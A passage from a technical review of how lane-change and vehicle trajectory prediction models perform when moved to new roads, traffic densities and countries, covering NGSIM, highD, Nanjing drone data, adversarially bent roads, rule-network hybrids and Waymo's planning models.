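| Transformer | 96.5% | 74.1% | 94% | 2% |
| Graph network | 96.0% | 75.8% | 94% | 1% |
| Recurrent network | 95.5% | 75.6% | 94% | 3% |
| Variable-weight model | 92.1% | 76.2% | 89% | 1% |
| Hierarchical LSTM | 91.2% | 75.4% | 91% | 3% |
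| Behaviour cloning (plain imitation) | 84.8% | 74.1% | 78% | 2% |
| MOBIL | 62.7% | not tested | 48% | – |

F1 scores fell by 11 to 22 points. Qiu and colleagues' model still ranked first and behaviour cloning still ranked last, but the transformer dropped from second to sixth and the variable-weight model rose from fifth to second.

The F1 scores make the transfer look more successful than it was, because they are averages weighted by how common each answer is. Qiu and colleagues do not report how many lane changes the models recognised on highD, but this can be calculated from their other figures. For all seven models, the published accuracy, precision and F1 are consistent with each other if one answer accounts for about 84% of the highD windows. That answer is presumably "keep lane", which made up 69% of the I-80 windows. The last column of the table comes from the same calculation.

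A program that always predicted "keep lane" would be right in 84% of those windows and have a weighted F1 of 76.5%. None of the seven models reached that accuracy, and only Qiu and colleagues' model had a higher F1. The variable-weight model came second because it hardly ever predicted a lane change. Qiu and colleagues say the results confirm that what their model learned about cooperation transfers beyond the training data, but the results are poor evidence for that because the model missed 93% of lane changes.

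Six of the seven models predicted "change" more often for drivers who kept their lane than for drivers who changed. This is worse than guessing and may mean that the inputs were not comparable, as in the first version of the Hong Kong study. NGSIM records positions in feet ten times a second and highD in metres 25 times a second, so a conversion mistake is possible, though nothing in the paper confirms one. The models may also have failed because they were trained only on slow traffic.

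Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in traffic density, road geometry and camera viewpoint. The country also changed, although the comparison in *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* suggests that this need not reduce performance much. The transfer gap cannot be calculated because nobody trained the same models on highD. Other models trained on highD recognise most of its lane changes, so the German traffic is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

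### Gaps, speeds and motives

Traffic on I-80 moved at less than half the typical speeds in highD, and drivers leave larger gaps at higher speeds. With the "normal" settings of the Intelligent Driver Model, a driver in steady traffic keeps about 15 m from the car ahead at 30 km/h and about 61 m at 100 km/h. The gaps that drivers accepted on I-80, like the merging model's thresholds, are therefore a poor guide to faster traffic.

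Drivers also change lanes for different reasons in dense and light traffic. In a jam, they switch to whichever queue is moving faster or try to reach an exit in time. In free-flowing traffic, they mostly overtake slower vehicles, often lorries, and in Germany they then have to move back to the right. Moving back usually doesn't let them drive faster, so a model that has learned to look for a faster lane has no basis for predicting it.

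*Towards Incorporating Contextual Knowledge into the Prediction of Driving Behavior* (2020) found that drivers changing lanes in dense traffic edge towards the lane line for a long time and then cross it quickly, while lane changes in light traffic are smoother. As density rose, the paper's predictions of sideways position five seconds ahead improved for vehicles keeping their lane but not for those changing lanes.

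Density does not act evenly across its range, either. *SWIFT* (2026), a path predictor, distinguishes three kinds of traffic using a model in which each driver aims for a speed $V(s)$ that depends on the gap $s$, and approaches it at a rate $a$. A small disturbance dies out if

$$V'(s)<\frac{a}{2}.$$

When $a$ is 1 per second, traffic is stable as long as drivers speed up by less than 0.5 m/s for each extra metre of gap. This condition holds on an open road, where drivers already travel at the speed they want, and in a dense jam, where they respond little to small changes in the gap. At densities in between, a slight slowdown can grow into a stop-and-go wave.

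Researchers disagree on what counts as congestion. *SWIFT* classes 90% of its NGSIM samples as free flow, although most studies call the same recordings congested. *Modeling mandatory and discretionary lane changes using dynamic interaction networks* (2022) sets the threshold at 35 cars per mile of lane, or one every 46 m. A claim that a model works "in congestion" is therefore unclear without a density or speed.

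### Other tests between dense and light traffic

*SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) tested the opposite direction, training models on highD and testing them on NGSIM. The models predict the speeds of vehicles driving in a line, so the results are only indirect evidence about lane-change models. The LSTM that had been most accurate on highD was off by an average of 3.3 m/s on US-101 and 3.7 m/s on I-80, where that is more than a third of the typical speed. The paper's own network, which has physical constraints built into its training, was off by about 1.3 m/s on both. As in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the original dataset was a poor guide to which model would do best on another.

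Smaller differences in density can matter too. *Beyond RMSE* (2022) compared how often drivers on the two NGSIM freeways moved into a faster lane. On I-80, the more congested freeway, the rate was steady whatever time window the researchers used. Some learned models wrongly predicted one freeway's pattern on the other.

Car-following, or adjusting speed to the vehicle ahead, seems to transfer more easily. The formula terms that *NOVA* found for it lost 2.5 points of R² (the share of variation explained) when transferred from one freeway to the other, and 2.8 points in the reverse direction. These losses are small in absolute terms, but the formula explained only about 16% of the variation in acceleration in the study's main test.

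### From California to a merge in Nanjing

*Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (Laughter, 2026) trained a graph network on both NGSIM freeways and tested it on a Chinese expressway. An LSTM processes three seconds of each vehicle's movement, and graph attention combines the results across vehicles. The network initially gives extra weight to pairs of vehicles in which one is merging, and training adjusts that weight.

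The test site is a five-lane merge in Nanjing, where a drone filmed 1,420 vehicles in free-flowing traffic for under seven minutes. Laughter measured the average distance between the predicted and true positions over the whole prediction. Laughter fine-tuned the model on about 729 vehicles from a ten-lane section of the same expressway, freezing the LSTM and retraining the rest of the network.

| Average error over the next | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s |
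|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM, vehicles held back from training | 17.39 m | 19.75 m | 22.91 m |
| Nanjing merge, no retraining | 4.12 m | 10.78 m | 17.41 m |
| Nanjing merge, after fine-tuning | 0.87 m | 2.52 m | 5.03 m |

Fine-tuning on vehicles from a five-and-a-half-minute recording removed 71% to 79% of the error. But the network did worse on the freeways it was trained on than in China, so the first two rows cannot measure a loss from transfer. Its one-second error on NGSIM is also implausibly large, because at the speeds recorded there, predicting that every vehicle would stop instantly would give an error of only about 4 to 7 m.

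Laughter attributes the 17 m error to the raw NGSIM data, which the study deliberately left unfiltered. According to *NOVA*, the positions jitter by only about 10 cm, so that noise alone cannot produce such a large error. Wrong records of which vehicle follows which and a fault in the program may each explain part of it.

The way the error grows in Nanjing suggests that the model misjudged the vehicles' speed. Before fine-tuning, the predicted final position was off by 7.1 m after one second, 21.1 m after three and 34.4 m after five. The error grows by about 7 m every second, as it would if the speed were wrong by about 25 km/h. Traffic was slow on the training freeways but free-flowing at the Nanjing merge, so this test may largely measure how well the model handles a change in speed rather than a new road layout.

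Road layout alone can still cause problems. One of the network's inputs is the lane number divided by the highest lane number, which is as hard to transfer between roads as DSiGAT's lane numbers. Shi and colleagues point out that lane numbers in exiD may not run in order where ramps join the main road, so a program cannot rely on them to tell a left lane change from a right one.

The fine-tuned network's results give some evidence that a change of road layout can reduce accuracy only slightly. Its one-second error was 0.84 m on held-out vehicles from the ten-lane section and 0.87 m at the five-lane merge. Its three-second error was slightly lower at the merge. This is a mild test because the two sites are on the same expressway and were filmed in the same way.

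Laughter did not train a network from scratch on the 729 vehicles, so the Californian data may have contributed little to the gain. The study also did not test the simplest baseline, which assumes that each vehicle keeps its present speed. If a car accelerates steadily at 1 m/s², that assumption is wrong by 0.5 m after one second. The fine-tuned network's predicted final position was off by 1.43 m, so it may be no better than the baseline.

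### After a crash, in three places

*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* comes closest to testing new roads with similar traffic. The researchers flew drones over a merging section in Nanjing during the morning peak for a year and recorded 50 crashes. They extracted 1,374 lane changes by drivers getting around the crashed vehicles and used 70% for training. Another 325 lane changes came from a second site in Nanjing and 117 from Chongqing.

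These drivers started moving over at an average of 1.3 m/s, about walking pace, and 79% of them lost at least one gap because the car behind in the next lane did not yield, compared with 22% in discretionary lane changes at the same site. The study's model, CIT, therefore predicts whether the car behind will yield and uses that prediction to predict the path of the driver changing lanes. The researchers compared CIT with CS-LSTM, an older network that places vehicles on a grid to represent their interactions. The table gives the average error, with the increase over the original site in brackets.

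| | Original site | Second Nanjing site | Chongqing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIT, next 3 s | 0.246 m | 0.251 m (+2%) | 0.267 m (+9%) |
| CS-LSTM, next 3 s | 0.272 m | 0.308 m (+13%) | 0.324 m (+19%) |
| CIT, next 5 s | 0.713 m | 0.761 m (+7%) | 0.784 m (+10%) |
| CS-LSTM, next 5 s | 0.803 m | 0.917 m (+14%) | 0.970 m (+21%) |

CS-LSTM's error grew about twice as much as CIT's, or more, though the largest increase, for CS-LSTM in Chongqing, was only 17 cm. Predicting whether a car would yield helped at both new sites, perhaps because a car that doesn't yield blocks a lane change in Chongqing just as it does in Nanjing.

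The researchers split the original data at random, so lane changes around the same crash could fall into both the training and test sets. This probably lowered the errors at the original site and so exaggerated the increases. The experiment also covers only very slow traffic, so it gives no reason to expect equally small losses at 100 km/h, where the same relative error in speed would put a car many metres from its predicted position.

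### A path is not a decision

Neither Laughter's network nor the crash study's models decide whether to change lanes, so their errors in metres cannot be converted into accuracy or F1. The average distance error is the same for a 2 m error along the road as for a 2 m error sideways, although the first may make no difference to a decision and the second can put a vehicle in the wrong lane.

Every test case in the crash study was a lane change, so the model never had to distinguish drivers about to change lanes from those staying in their lane, the task that Qiu and colleagues' models failed on highD. It could not raise a false alarm, and its score does not depend on how often drivers change lanes. A decision model moved to Chongqing could therefore lose less than 10%, or much more.

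Path errors still matter to an automated vehicle that uses predicted paths to choose its own lane. If it misjudges the speed of a car behind by 7 m/s, its estimate of the lag gap will be wrong by 21 m after three seconds. Low average errors do not guarantee usable predictions either. After fine-tuning, Laughter's network predicted that vehicles would come within 2 m of each other in 95% of cases, almost the same as before. A planner that relied on those predictions would hardly ever find a safe gap.

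### Roads redrawn by computer

In an earlier experiment, the researchers changed the road itself. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, took scenes from Argoverse, a collection of recorded city driving from Pittsburgh and Miami, and bent the road ahead of the car. Each point of the road at a distance $s_x$ ahead and $s_y$ to the side moved to

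$$\tilde s=(s_x,\;s_y+f(s_x-b)),\qquad b=5\text{ m}.$$

The function $f$ is zero for negative inputs, so the road behind the car and for the first 5 m ahead did not change. Beyond that, $f$ added a single turn, two opposite turns or a series of ripples. To keep the scenes drivable, the researchers slowed the approaching car wherever it exceeded $\sqrt{\mu g R}$, the highest speed at which tyres with friction coefficient $\mu$ can grip on a bend of radius $R$. With their value of 0.7 for $\mu$, that speed is about 67 km/h on a bend with a 50 m radius.

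For each scene, a search tried different bends and kept the one that pushed most of the predicted path off the road. The table gives the share of scenes in which at least one predicted point was off the road.

| | Original roads | Altered roads |
|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| Rule-based model | 0% | 0% |

The three learned predictors were among the best of their time. Their failure rates are worst cases, because Bahari and colleagues searched for the most damaging bend, so they don't measure how often the predictors would fail in an average new city. The rule-based model follows the centre of the lane, so it was bound to do well on this measure, but its result confirms that the altered roads were drivable. The researchers also searched maps for real streets resembling the altered ones and found places in New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico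 where a predictor failed.

The researchers suspect that the models had learned to predict a car's path without using the road layout. In most training scenes, the car's recent movement shows where it is going, so a model can do well by continuing that movement. When the road is bent ahead of the point where the recorded movement ends, that movement no longer shows where the car will go. Lane-change models that rely on sideways drift have a similar weakness.

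Further training on altered scenes cut LaneGCN's failures from 66% to 46% without making it less accurate on the original roads. *Stay on Track* (2023) did better by converting the inputs of existing predictors to road-aligned coordinates, like those in the Hong Kong study, so that the models did not have to learn about bends from examples. This reduced off-road predictions by more than 90% on the same test.

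Newer networks alone have not solved the problem. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) tested two, AutoBots and Wayformer, on altered roads from two datasets, and averaged the results over all the bends instead of choosing the worst. Their off-road scores were 2.4 to 6 times as high as on the original roads. Extra penalties during training lowered the scores on both kinds of road, but those on altered roads were still three to eight times as high as on the original ones.

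Tests in real places also show that location matters. *UniTraj* (2024) found a clear performance gap when it moved path predictors between cities, and *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (2024) found that predictions were substantially worse in places left out of training. Cities differ in traffic and drivers as well as streets, so these results cannot show how much of the loss comes from road layout.

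### Density or layout

The evidence is stronger for road layout than for traffic density. Bahari and colleagues changed only the road's shape and, where necessary, the approach speed, so the shape must have caused most of the failures. The crash study kept the type of traffic roughly constant and found a small drop in performance at both new sites. However, all of this evidence concerns paths, and the large effects come from sharp bends found on city streets but not on motorways.

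None of the experiments on recorded traffic changed density alone. Qiu and colleagues' models failed on highD, but highD differed from their training data in density, road, country and camera, and the models' inputs may also have been wrong. The simulated tests described earlier varied only density, and policies succeeded less often in denser traffic. However, denser traffic is harder for any policy, so the drop may not reflect poor generalisation.

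On ordinary motorways, changes in traffic density may well prove to be a bigger problem than changes in road layout, although the evidence on density is weaker. The lane-change models failed almost completely when they moved from slow to fast traffic, while the path predictors performed almost as well on different merging sections in similar traffic. Researchers could test the effect of density by training one version of a model on rush-hour traffic and another on midday traffic from the same stretch of road, then comparing them at midday.

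## Combining traffic rules with learned models to improve transfer

The models that Qiu and colleagues trained on the slow traffic of I-80 missed nearly all the lane changes in highD. One proposed remedy is to build traffic rules into the model. A network may learn from one freeway that drivers accept 10 m gaps, but such gaps could be unsuitable elsewhere. A rule such as "do not force the car behind to brake hard" makes sense on any road, so a model built around it should lose less accuracy when the road changes.

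Huang and colleagues argue for hybrid models because the rule keeps behaviour stable while the learned part adapts to the situation, though they note that hybrids take more expertise and computing power to build. The lane-change predictor *KnowLCP* is based on the same reasoning, and its network takes measures of risk, vehicle physics and the strength of a driver's intention as inputs.

Testing whether traffic rules improve transfer requires training a hybrid model and a purely learned model in one place and scoring both in another. A higher score for the hybrid in the new place does not by itself show better transfer, because the hybrid may also have scored higher where it was trained.

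### A weighted average of a rule and a network

Han (2024), in *Modeling lane changes using parallel learning*, ran such a test. The rule is a discrete-choice model, which gives each lane a score called its utility and turns the two scores into a probability of changing:

$$p_{\text{beh}}=\frac{e^{U_T}}{e^{U_C}+e^{U_T}}$$

$U_T$ is the utility of the target lane and $U_C$ that of the current lane, each a weighted sum of quantities such as gaps and speeds. A neural network computes its own probability, $p_{\text{nn}}$, from speeds, accelerations and distances. The hybrid combines the two:

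$$p=\alpha_1\,p_{\text{beh}}+\alpha_2\,p_{\text{nn}}$$

Han first calibrates the discrete-choice model on real lane changes. During training, the program repeatedly sets the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ to minimise the squared difference between $p$ and what drivers did.

Suppose the target lane has a utility of 1.5 and the current lane 0.7. The rule then gives a 69% probability of changing lanes. If the network gives 40%, and the weights are 0.4 for the rule and 0.6 for the network, the combined probability is 0.4 × 0.69 + 0.6 × 0.40, or 52%. The hybrid therefore predicts a lane change, which the network alone would not.

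The rule also influences what the network learns. Its training loss is

$$\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}\,B(p_{\text{beh}},p_{\text{nn}})+\frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}\,B(D,p_{\text{nn}}),$$

where $D$ is 1 if the driver changed lanes and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for probabilities that differ from a target. This is equivalent to training the network on a mixture of the driver's choice and the rule's opinion. In the example, the target is 0.88 if the driver changed lanes and 0.28 if the driver stayed. The network therefore has less reason to fit local quirks that contradict the rule.

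Han trained the models on drone recordings from one site in Nanjing and tested them, without retraining, at a second site in the same city. They included the hybrid and several purely learned models (a support vector machine, two tree-based classifiers, an ordinary neural network and a deep belief network). The hybrid was the most accurate at the first site, where it was right in 76% of cases. Every model did worse at the second site, but the hybrid was still the most accurate.

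That ranking is encouraging, but it does not show that the hybrid lost less accuracy at the second site. Han plots the scores at both sites without stating the size of each drop, and a model that scores higher at the first site can still score higher at the second after an equal drop. The plain discrete-choice model also became less accurate at the second site, so the change of road affected the rule too.

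The deep belief network scored below 76% even at the first site, while the 2019 deep belief network reached 99.32% on its selected NGSIM cases. This difference shows how much such scores depend on the data.

Averaging also protects the hybrid model less against the network's errors than a veto would. Suppose the rule has a weight of 0.4 and the network 0.6, and in unfamiliar traffic the network gives a 5% probability to a lane change that the driver is about to make. Even if the rule gave the change a probability of 100%, the combined probability would be only 43%. The weights are set using traffic similar to the network's training data, where the network is most accurate, so they may give it too much influence elsewhere.

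Knowledge of how drivers interact may also help with path prediction. The model in *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*, which predicts whether the follower will yield, was more accurate than existing models and reportedly stayed accurate at other sites. However, its yielding step is learned, so the result only indirectly supports building in fixed rules.

### MOBIL rewritten by a language model

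A learned system can also rewrite the rule itself. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent*, built TR-Agent, in which a language model proposes a change to a traffic formula, writes the code, and uses the test results to try again. It used GPT-4, which far more capable models have since replaced, and each improved formula cost about one or two dollars to produce.

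One of the agent's tasks was to improve MOBIL on data from I-80. The first revision replaced the limit on the new follower's braking with minimum distances to the two vehicles in the target lane. Later revisions changed the incentive and the threshold, so the distance limits apparently stayed. If so, the final version lacked the braking limit, the principle that should hold on any road.

The final incentive rule is

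$$\tilde a_n-a_o>\text{75th percentile of the car's own past accelerations}.$$

In MOBIL's notation, $\tilde a_n$ is the new follower's acceleration after the lane change and $a_o$ is the old follower's acceleration before it. The moving threshold is sensible for transfer because it adjusts to the driver and the traffic without recalibration. But the rule no longer includes the gain to the car changing lanes.

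In the earlier example of a car stuck behind a truck, that gain was 2.14 m/s², and the car would overtake under MOBIL with a politeness of 0.2. The revised formula leaves out this gain. Its left-hand side is −2.80 + 0.41, or −2.39 m/s², so the car would stay behind the truck unless it had been braking hard for most of its recorded past. This reading is somewhat uncertain because Guo and colleagues list the two followers in the opposite order beside the formula. Swapping them gives 0.36 − 0.20, or 0.16 m/s², and the car would overtake only if its threshold were lower than that.

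Guo and colleagues then tested the rule on highD and three NGSIM sites that the agent had not used. Two of these, Lankershim and Peachtree, are city streets.

| | Lankershim | Peachtree | US-101 | highD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, original MOBIL | 0.521 | 0.550 | 0.524 | 0.525 |
| Precision, rewritten | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.531 |
| Recall, original MOBIL | 0.762 | 0.465 | 0.616 | 0.590 |
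| Recall, rewritten | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.947 | 0.970 |
| Non-changes judged "change", original (inferred) | 70% | 38% | 56% | 53% |
| Non-changes judged "change", rewritten (inferred) | 84% | 76% | 76% | 86% |

Recall rose sharply everywhere, mainly because the rewritten rule predicts "change" far more often than the original. Guo and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise, but the rewritten rule's F1 was only 0.69 to 0.71. Always predicting "change" would score 0.67, because half the test cases were lane changes. The rewritten rule's accuracy, calculated from the same figures, was 56% to 61%, compared with 53% to 54% for the original and 50% for random guessing.

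The improvement was real but small, and smallest on highD, the dataset least like I-80. On a road with 50 lane changes per 1,000 windows, a model performing as it did on highD would raise about 49 correct alarms and 814 false ones.

Guo and colleagues compared the rule only with other hand-designed models. One of these, LMRS from 2012, had a higher F1 on Lankershim (0.747 against 0.693) and scored within about 0.01 of the rule on the other three datasets. They did not test a purely learned model, so the experiment cannot show whether a rewritten rule transfers better than a network.

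### A motion filter corrected by a network

In DNC-IMM, Byun and Kong's adaptive filter, the classical part produces the final decision by comparing how well its three motion models fit the vehicle's movement. The network adjusts that comparison but cannot output a manoeuvre directly.

The first adjustment is to the matrix $\Pi$ of probabilities for switching between manoeuvres:

$$\Pi_t=\text{softmax}_{\text{row}}\big(\log\Pi_{\text{base}}+1.5\,\Delta_t\big)$$

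The network supplies the corrections $\Delta_t$, each between −3 and 3, and the softmax makes each row sum to 1. Suppose the base matrix gives a vehicle in its lane a 98% chance of staying there and a 1% chance of moving to each side. If there is a large gap on the left and the network outputs a correction of 3 for a left change, that entry is multiplied by $e^3$, or about 20. After rescaling, the probability of a left change is about 17%.

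The second adjustment raises or lowers the likelihood of each manoeuvre given the measurements by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7. During training, a penalty also discourages lane changes into nonexistent lanes, a rule that holds on any road.

Byun and Kong say that this design keeps the predictions physically consistent, but the limits on the network are loose. The network can change the ratio between two switching probabilities by a factor of up to about 8,000, and the ratio between two likelihoods by a factor of 55. If unfamiliar traffic leads the network to make large errors, the motion models will often be unable to compensate. An engineer could at least see which of the network's corrections caused a wrong prediction.

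The system was trained on 43 highD recordings, validated on 5 and tested on 12. The test recordings contain new vehicles but come from the same set of German motorways. In Byun and Kong's comparison, the system's average macro F1 was 0.937, against 0.929 for the convolutional network of Mozaffari and colleagues, so a purely learned model was almost as good on familiar roads. The two have not been compared on a different dataset, where the filter's structure should matter more.

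### Re-estimating the decision threshold

Other systems adapt how the car uses the network's output without changing the network. *A Bayesian inference based adaptive lane change prediction model* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2021) uses an LSTM to predict the lane changes of nearby vehicles. An ordinary classifier might predict a change whenever the probability exceeds 50%, but this model uses Bayesian inference to update that threshold as new observations arrive.

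A change in how often drivers change lanes shows why this can help. Suppose a network gives accurate probabilities on a road with 50 lane changes per 1,000 windows, and the car moves to a road with 10. If lane changes look the same on both roads, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a change by

$$\frac{10/990}{50/950}\approx 0.19.$$

An output of 50% on the new road then corresponds to a true probability of only 16%. To predict a lane change only when it is more likely than not, the car should raise its threshold to 84%. The car can estimate the new rate by counting how often nearby vehicles change lanes, without retraining the network.

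Adjusting the decision threshold can correct a network that predicts lane changes too often or too rarely, but not one that ranks situations wrongly. If a network assigns a 30% probability of changing lanes to drivers who are about to do so and 10% to the others, a threshold of 20% separates them perfectly. But six of the seven models that Qiu and colleagues transferred to highD predicted "change" more often for drivers who stayed in their lane than for those who changed. Lowering the threshold for such a model would add false alarms faster than correct predictions of a lane change.

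On highD, the adaptive model was 93.6% to 97.5% accurate for vehicles in the lane to the left and 94.3% to 98.0% for those in the lane to the right. Wang and colleagues compared it with the plain LSTM, a purely learned model, and found that it helped most where the LSTM predicted drivers' decisions poorly. They tested both models on the same changes in traffic, but only within highD, so the comparison did not test transfer to congested Californian freeways or to another country.

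### Learning from drivers on the new road

Online learning continuously fine-tunes the model while the car is in use. Huang and colleagues describe a system built by Gu, Han and Yu in 2020, whose decision model uses XGBoost and is first trained on stored recordings. A second model, based on an autoencoder, detects lane changes made by drivers on the road, and these become new training examples for the decision model.

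Lane changes are well suited to this because a car can label its own training examples. It can record a neighbour's gaps and speeds, then wait a few seconds to see whether the neighbour changes lanes. In traffic like that in highD, where a vehicle changes lanes roughly once every two minutes, a car with eight visible neighbours could collect 46 lane changes, the number Kumar used for training, in about a quarter of an hour. In sparse traffic it would take much longer.

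If the recognition model was trained in the old place, it may mislabel examples from the new one, and the decision model will then learn from those errors. Recent examples can also displace rare but important ones, such as drivers swerving around an obstacle. A system that copies whatever it observes will learn dangerous local habits along with harmless ones, which is a reason to keep a safety rule fixed while the rest of the model learns.

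Huang and colleagues cite the system as a way to adapt to new environments, but report no comparison with a frozen copy of the same model on a new road. Such a comparison would show how much the new examples help.

### Rules need recalibration too

The main objection to combining traffic rules with learned models is that the rules also contain values that depend on local traffic. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that rule-based models often need a lot of manual tuning for new roads. Even MOBIL's rule against forcing the following vehicle to brake hard depends on such values, because MOBIL uses a car-following model to predict how hard that vehicle will brake.

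In the truck example, the new follower approaches at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 m. If drivers there prefer a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the Intelligent Driver Model predicts braking at 2.8 m/s², within the limit of 4 m/s². With a preferred time gap of 1.0 second it predicts 1.8 m/s², and with 2.1 seconds it predicts 4.2 m/s². The rule would therefore allow this lane change where drivers prefer either of the shorter gaps, but forbid it where they prefer 2.1 seconds.

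Recalibration may not be enough either. *NOVA* fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to NGSIM accelerations, and three of the model's five parameters reached the limits of their permitted ranges, including a desired speed of 144 km/h in congested traffic. The fitted model still predicted acceleration worse than always guessing the average (an R² of −68%). Predicting acceleration moment by moment is a harsh test of a model meant for simulating traffic, but MOBIL relies on those accelerations.

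One argument for rules is that they have far fewer parameters to adjust. MOBIL and the Intelligent Driver Model together have eight (five for car-following, plus the politeness, the threshold and the braking limit), while even a small neural network has thousands. Lu and colleagues' model of driving culture supports this argument, because re-estimating a few of its weights on a little local data made it much more accurate in two new countries. However, they compared it with an LSTM trained from scratch, which was unfair to learned models already trained on traffic elsewhere.

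A rule can also make up for missing data during training. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An evolutionary game theory-based machine learning framework for predicting mandatory lane change*, treat a merge as a game between the merging driver and the follower. The merging driver's probability $x$ of changing lanes evolves as

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x\,(W_{\text{change}}-\overline W),$$

where $W_{\text{change}}$ is the expected payoff from changing and $\overline W$ is the average payoff over both choices. The probability rises as long as changing pays better than average. The payoffs depend on the time to collision, the speed the follower would lose and the distance to the end of the lane. The game predicts a merge only if the driver is likely to change, the follower is likely to yield and the times to collision are long enough.

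These predictions guide the training of an ordinary classifier, which then makes the decisions. On NGSIM, the guided classifiers did better than unguided ones, especially when training data was sparse. This suggests that a developer could enter a new region with fewer local recordings, but the evidence about transfer is indirect, because having little data from a familiar freeway is not the same problem as having plenty of data from a different one.

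Part of a safety rule needs no local calibration. In any country, a follower 60 m behind a car that is 5 m/s slower and holds its speed has to brake at an average of at least 5² / (2 × 60), or about 0.2 m/s², to avoid hitting it. A limit on this minimum braking would transfer perfectly, but it would also permit many lane changes that drivers consider rude or alarming. The extra room drivers expect varies from place to place, so a model has to learn it from local drivers.

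Having few parameters to recalibrate is also less of an advantage for hybrids than for pure rules, because recalibrating a rule's eight parameters doesn't change what the network learned at the original location. In a design like Han's, a developer could recalibrate the rule and then re-estimate the two weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ from a small local sample. If the network performed poorly on the new road, its weight would fall and the hybrid would rely more on the rule.

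## Lane changes by automated vehicles now on public roads

Researchers have tested the combinations of rules and networks described above only on recordings. Waymo, an American company, runs driverless taxis, and its software also combines learned driving with separate checks. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company operates in 15 US cities.

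### One network for predicting and planning

Early automated vehicles relied on many single-purpose modules, and a separate lane-change decision model fits that design. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the result of this approach "modular spaghetti" and argues for fewer, larger networks.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the replacement. One network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging). A second, slower network, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire ahead when the lanes are clear. Both feed a third network, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. The full-size networks are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their output.

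Waymo does not explain how the car picks a lane, but no part of this design has to output "change left". The car changes lanes when the path it follows leads into the next lane.

A research model from the company shows how such a choice can be made. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that receives the road layout, the state of the traffic lights and five seconds of movement. It predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users in short steps. Each step depends on the earlier steps of all eight, so if one car begins to move over, the model can predict that the car behind will brake or close the gap. The transformer learns this reaction from recordings instead of calculating it with a fixed formula, as MOBIL does.

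For driving tests, the researchers fine-tuned the model to output only the car's own path along a given route. It generates 128 possible paths and picks the path $y_i$ with the lowest value of

$$\frac{1}{128}\sum_{j}\text{distance}(y_i,y_j)-\alpha\,\big(\text{progress}(y_i)-\text{average progress}\big).$$

The first term is the average distance from $y_i$ to all the paths, so it favours a typical path. The second favours paths that get further along the route, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. The car follows the chosen path for a tenth of a second and then repeats the calculation.

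Suppose 80 of the paths stay behind a truck and 48 overtake it, with paths of the same kind about 1 m apart on average and paths of different kinds about 15 m apart. The first term is then about 6.3 m for staying and 9.8 m for overtaking. If overtaking gains 30 m, the car changes lanes when $\alpha$ is above about 0.12. This setting works much like MOBIL's threshold. Baniodeh and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ so that all their models were about equally assertive.

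### Checks on the chosen path

In Waymo's taxis, a separate onboard system checks every path the network proposes and can reject any that would break a traffic law, exceed physical limits or risk a collision. This check is closer to the veto in the merging model trained in Los Angeles than to Han's weighted average, in which a confident network could outweigh the rule.

However, Waymo describes the checking system as "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so it is not a short list of rules like MOBIL and may also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Even a perfect rule needs a correct description of the road. For example, a rule against entering closed lanes cannot stop a car whose software has not recognised the closure.

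### Gains from scale

Baniodeh and colleagues had far more data than any of the academic studies. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, cut into 541 million overlapping examples. By comparison, the highD dataset contains 16.5 hours of drone recordings, although these show many vehicles at once.

They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (weights and biases), on computing budgets that differed by a factor of more than 100. The prediction loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what road users then did, fell as the computing budget $C$ grew:

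$$L(C)=a\,C^{b}+L_\infty.$$

The exponent $b$ is negative, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however much computing is used. The best number of parameters grew in proportion to $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of examples to $C^{0.44}$. With ten times as much computing, a developer should use about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many examples.

The best models were still about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same amount of computing. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving models need more data because most driving is uneventful, so rarer manoeuvres take many hours to collect. They are unsure whether $L_\infty$ reflects how unpredictable people are or the limits of their data and inputs.

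Models with lower loss also drove better in simulation. Each model drove 30-second scenarios among replayed vehicles and simulated ones that could react. A scenario counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as the computing budget rose, though Baniodeh and colleagues show this on a chart without stating the counts. They also did not score lane changes separately, so a model could have fewer failures because it followed other cars better, without choosing lanes any better.

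Another of their experiments bears on whether a car can learn to make decisions by observing other vehicles, as most lane-change decision models do. They trained models only on data from other road users, then used them to predict the Waymo car's behaviour. The predictions were reasonably good, and ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of driving by Waymo's own drivers. A company could therefore learn local driving habits from the traffic around its test cars. The conditions were favourable, however, because the same Waymo cars collected all the data.

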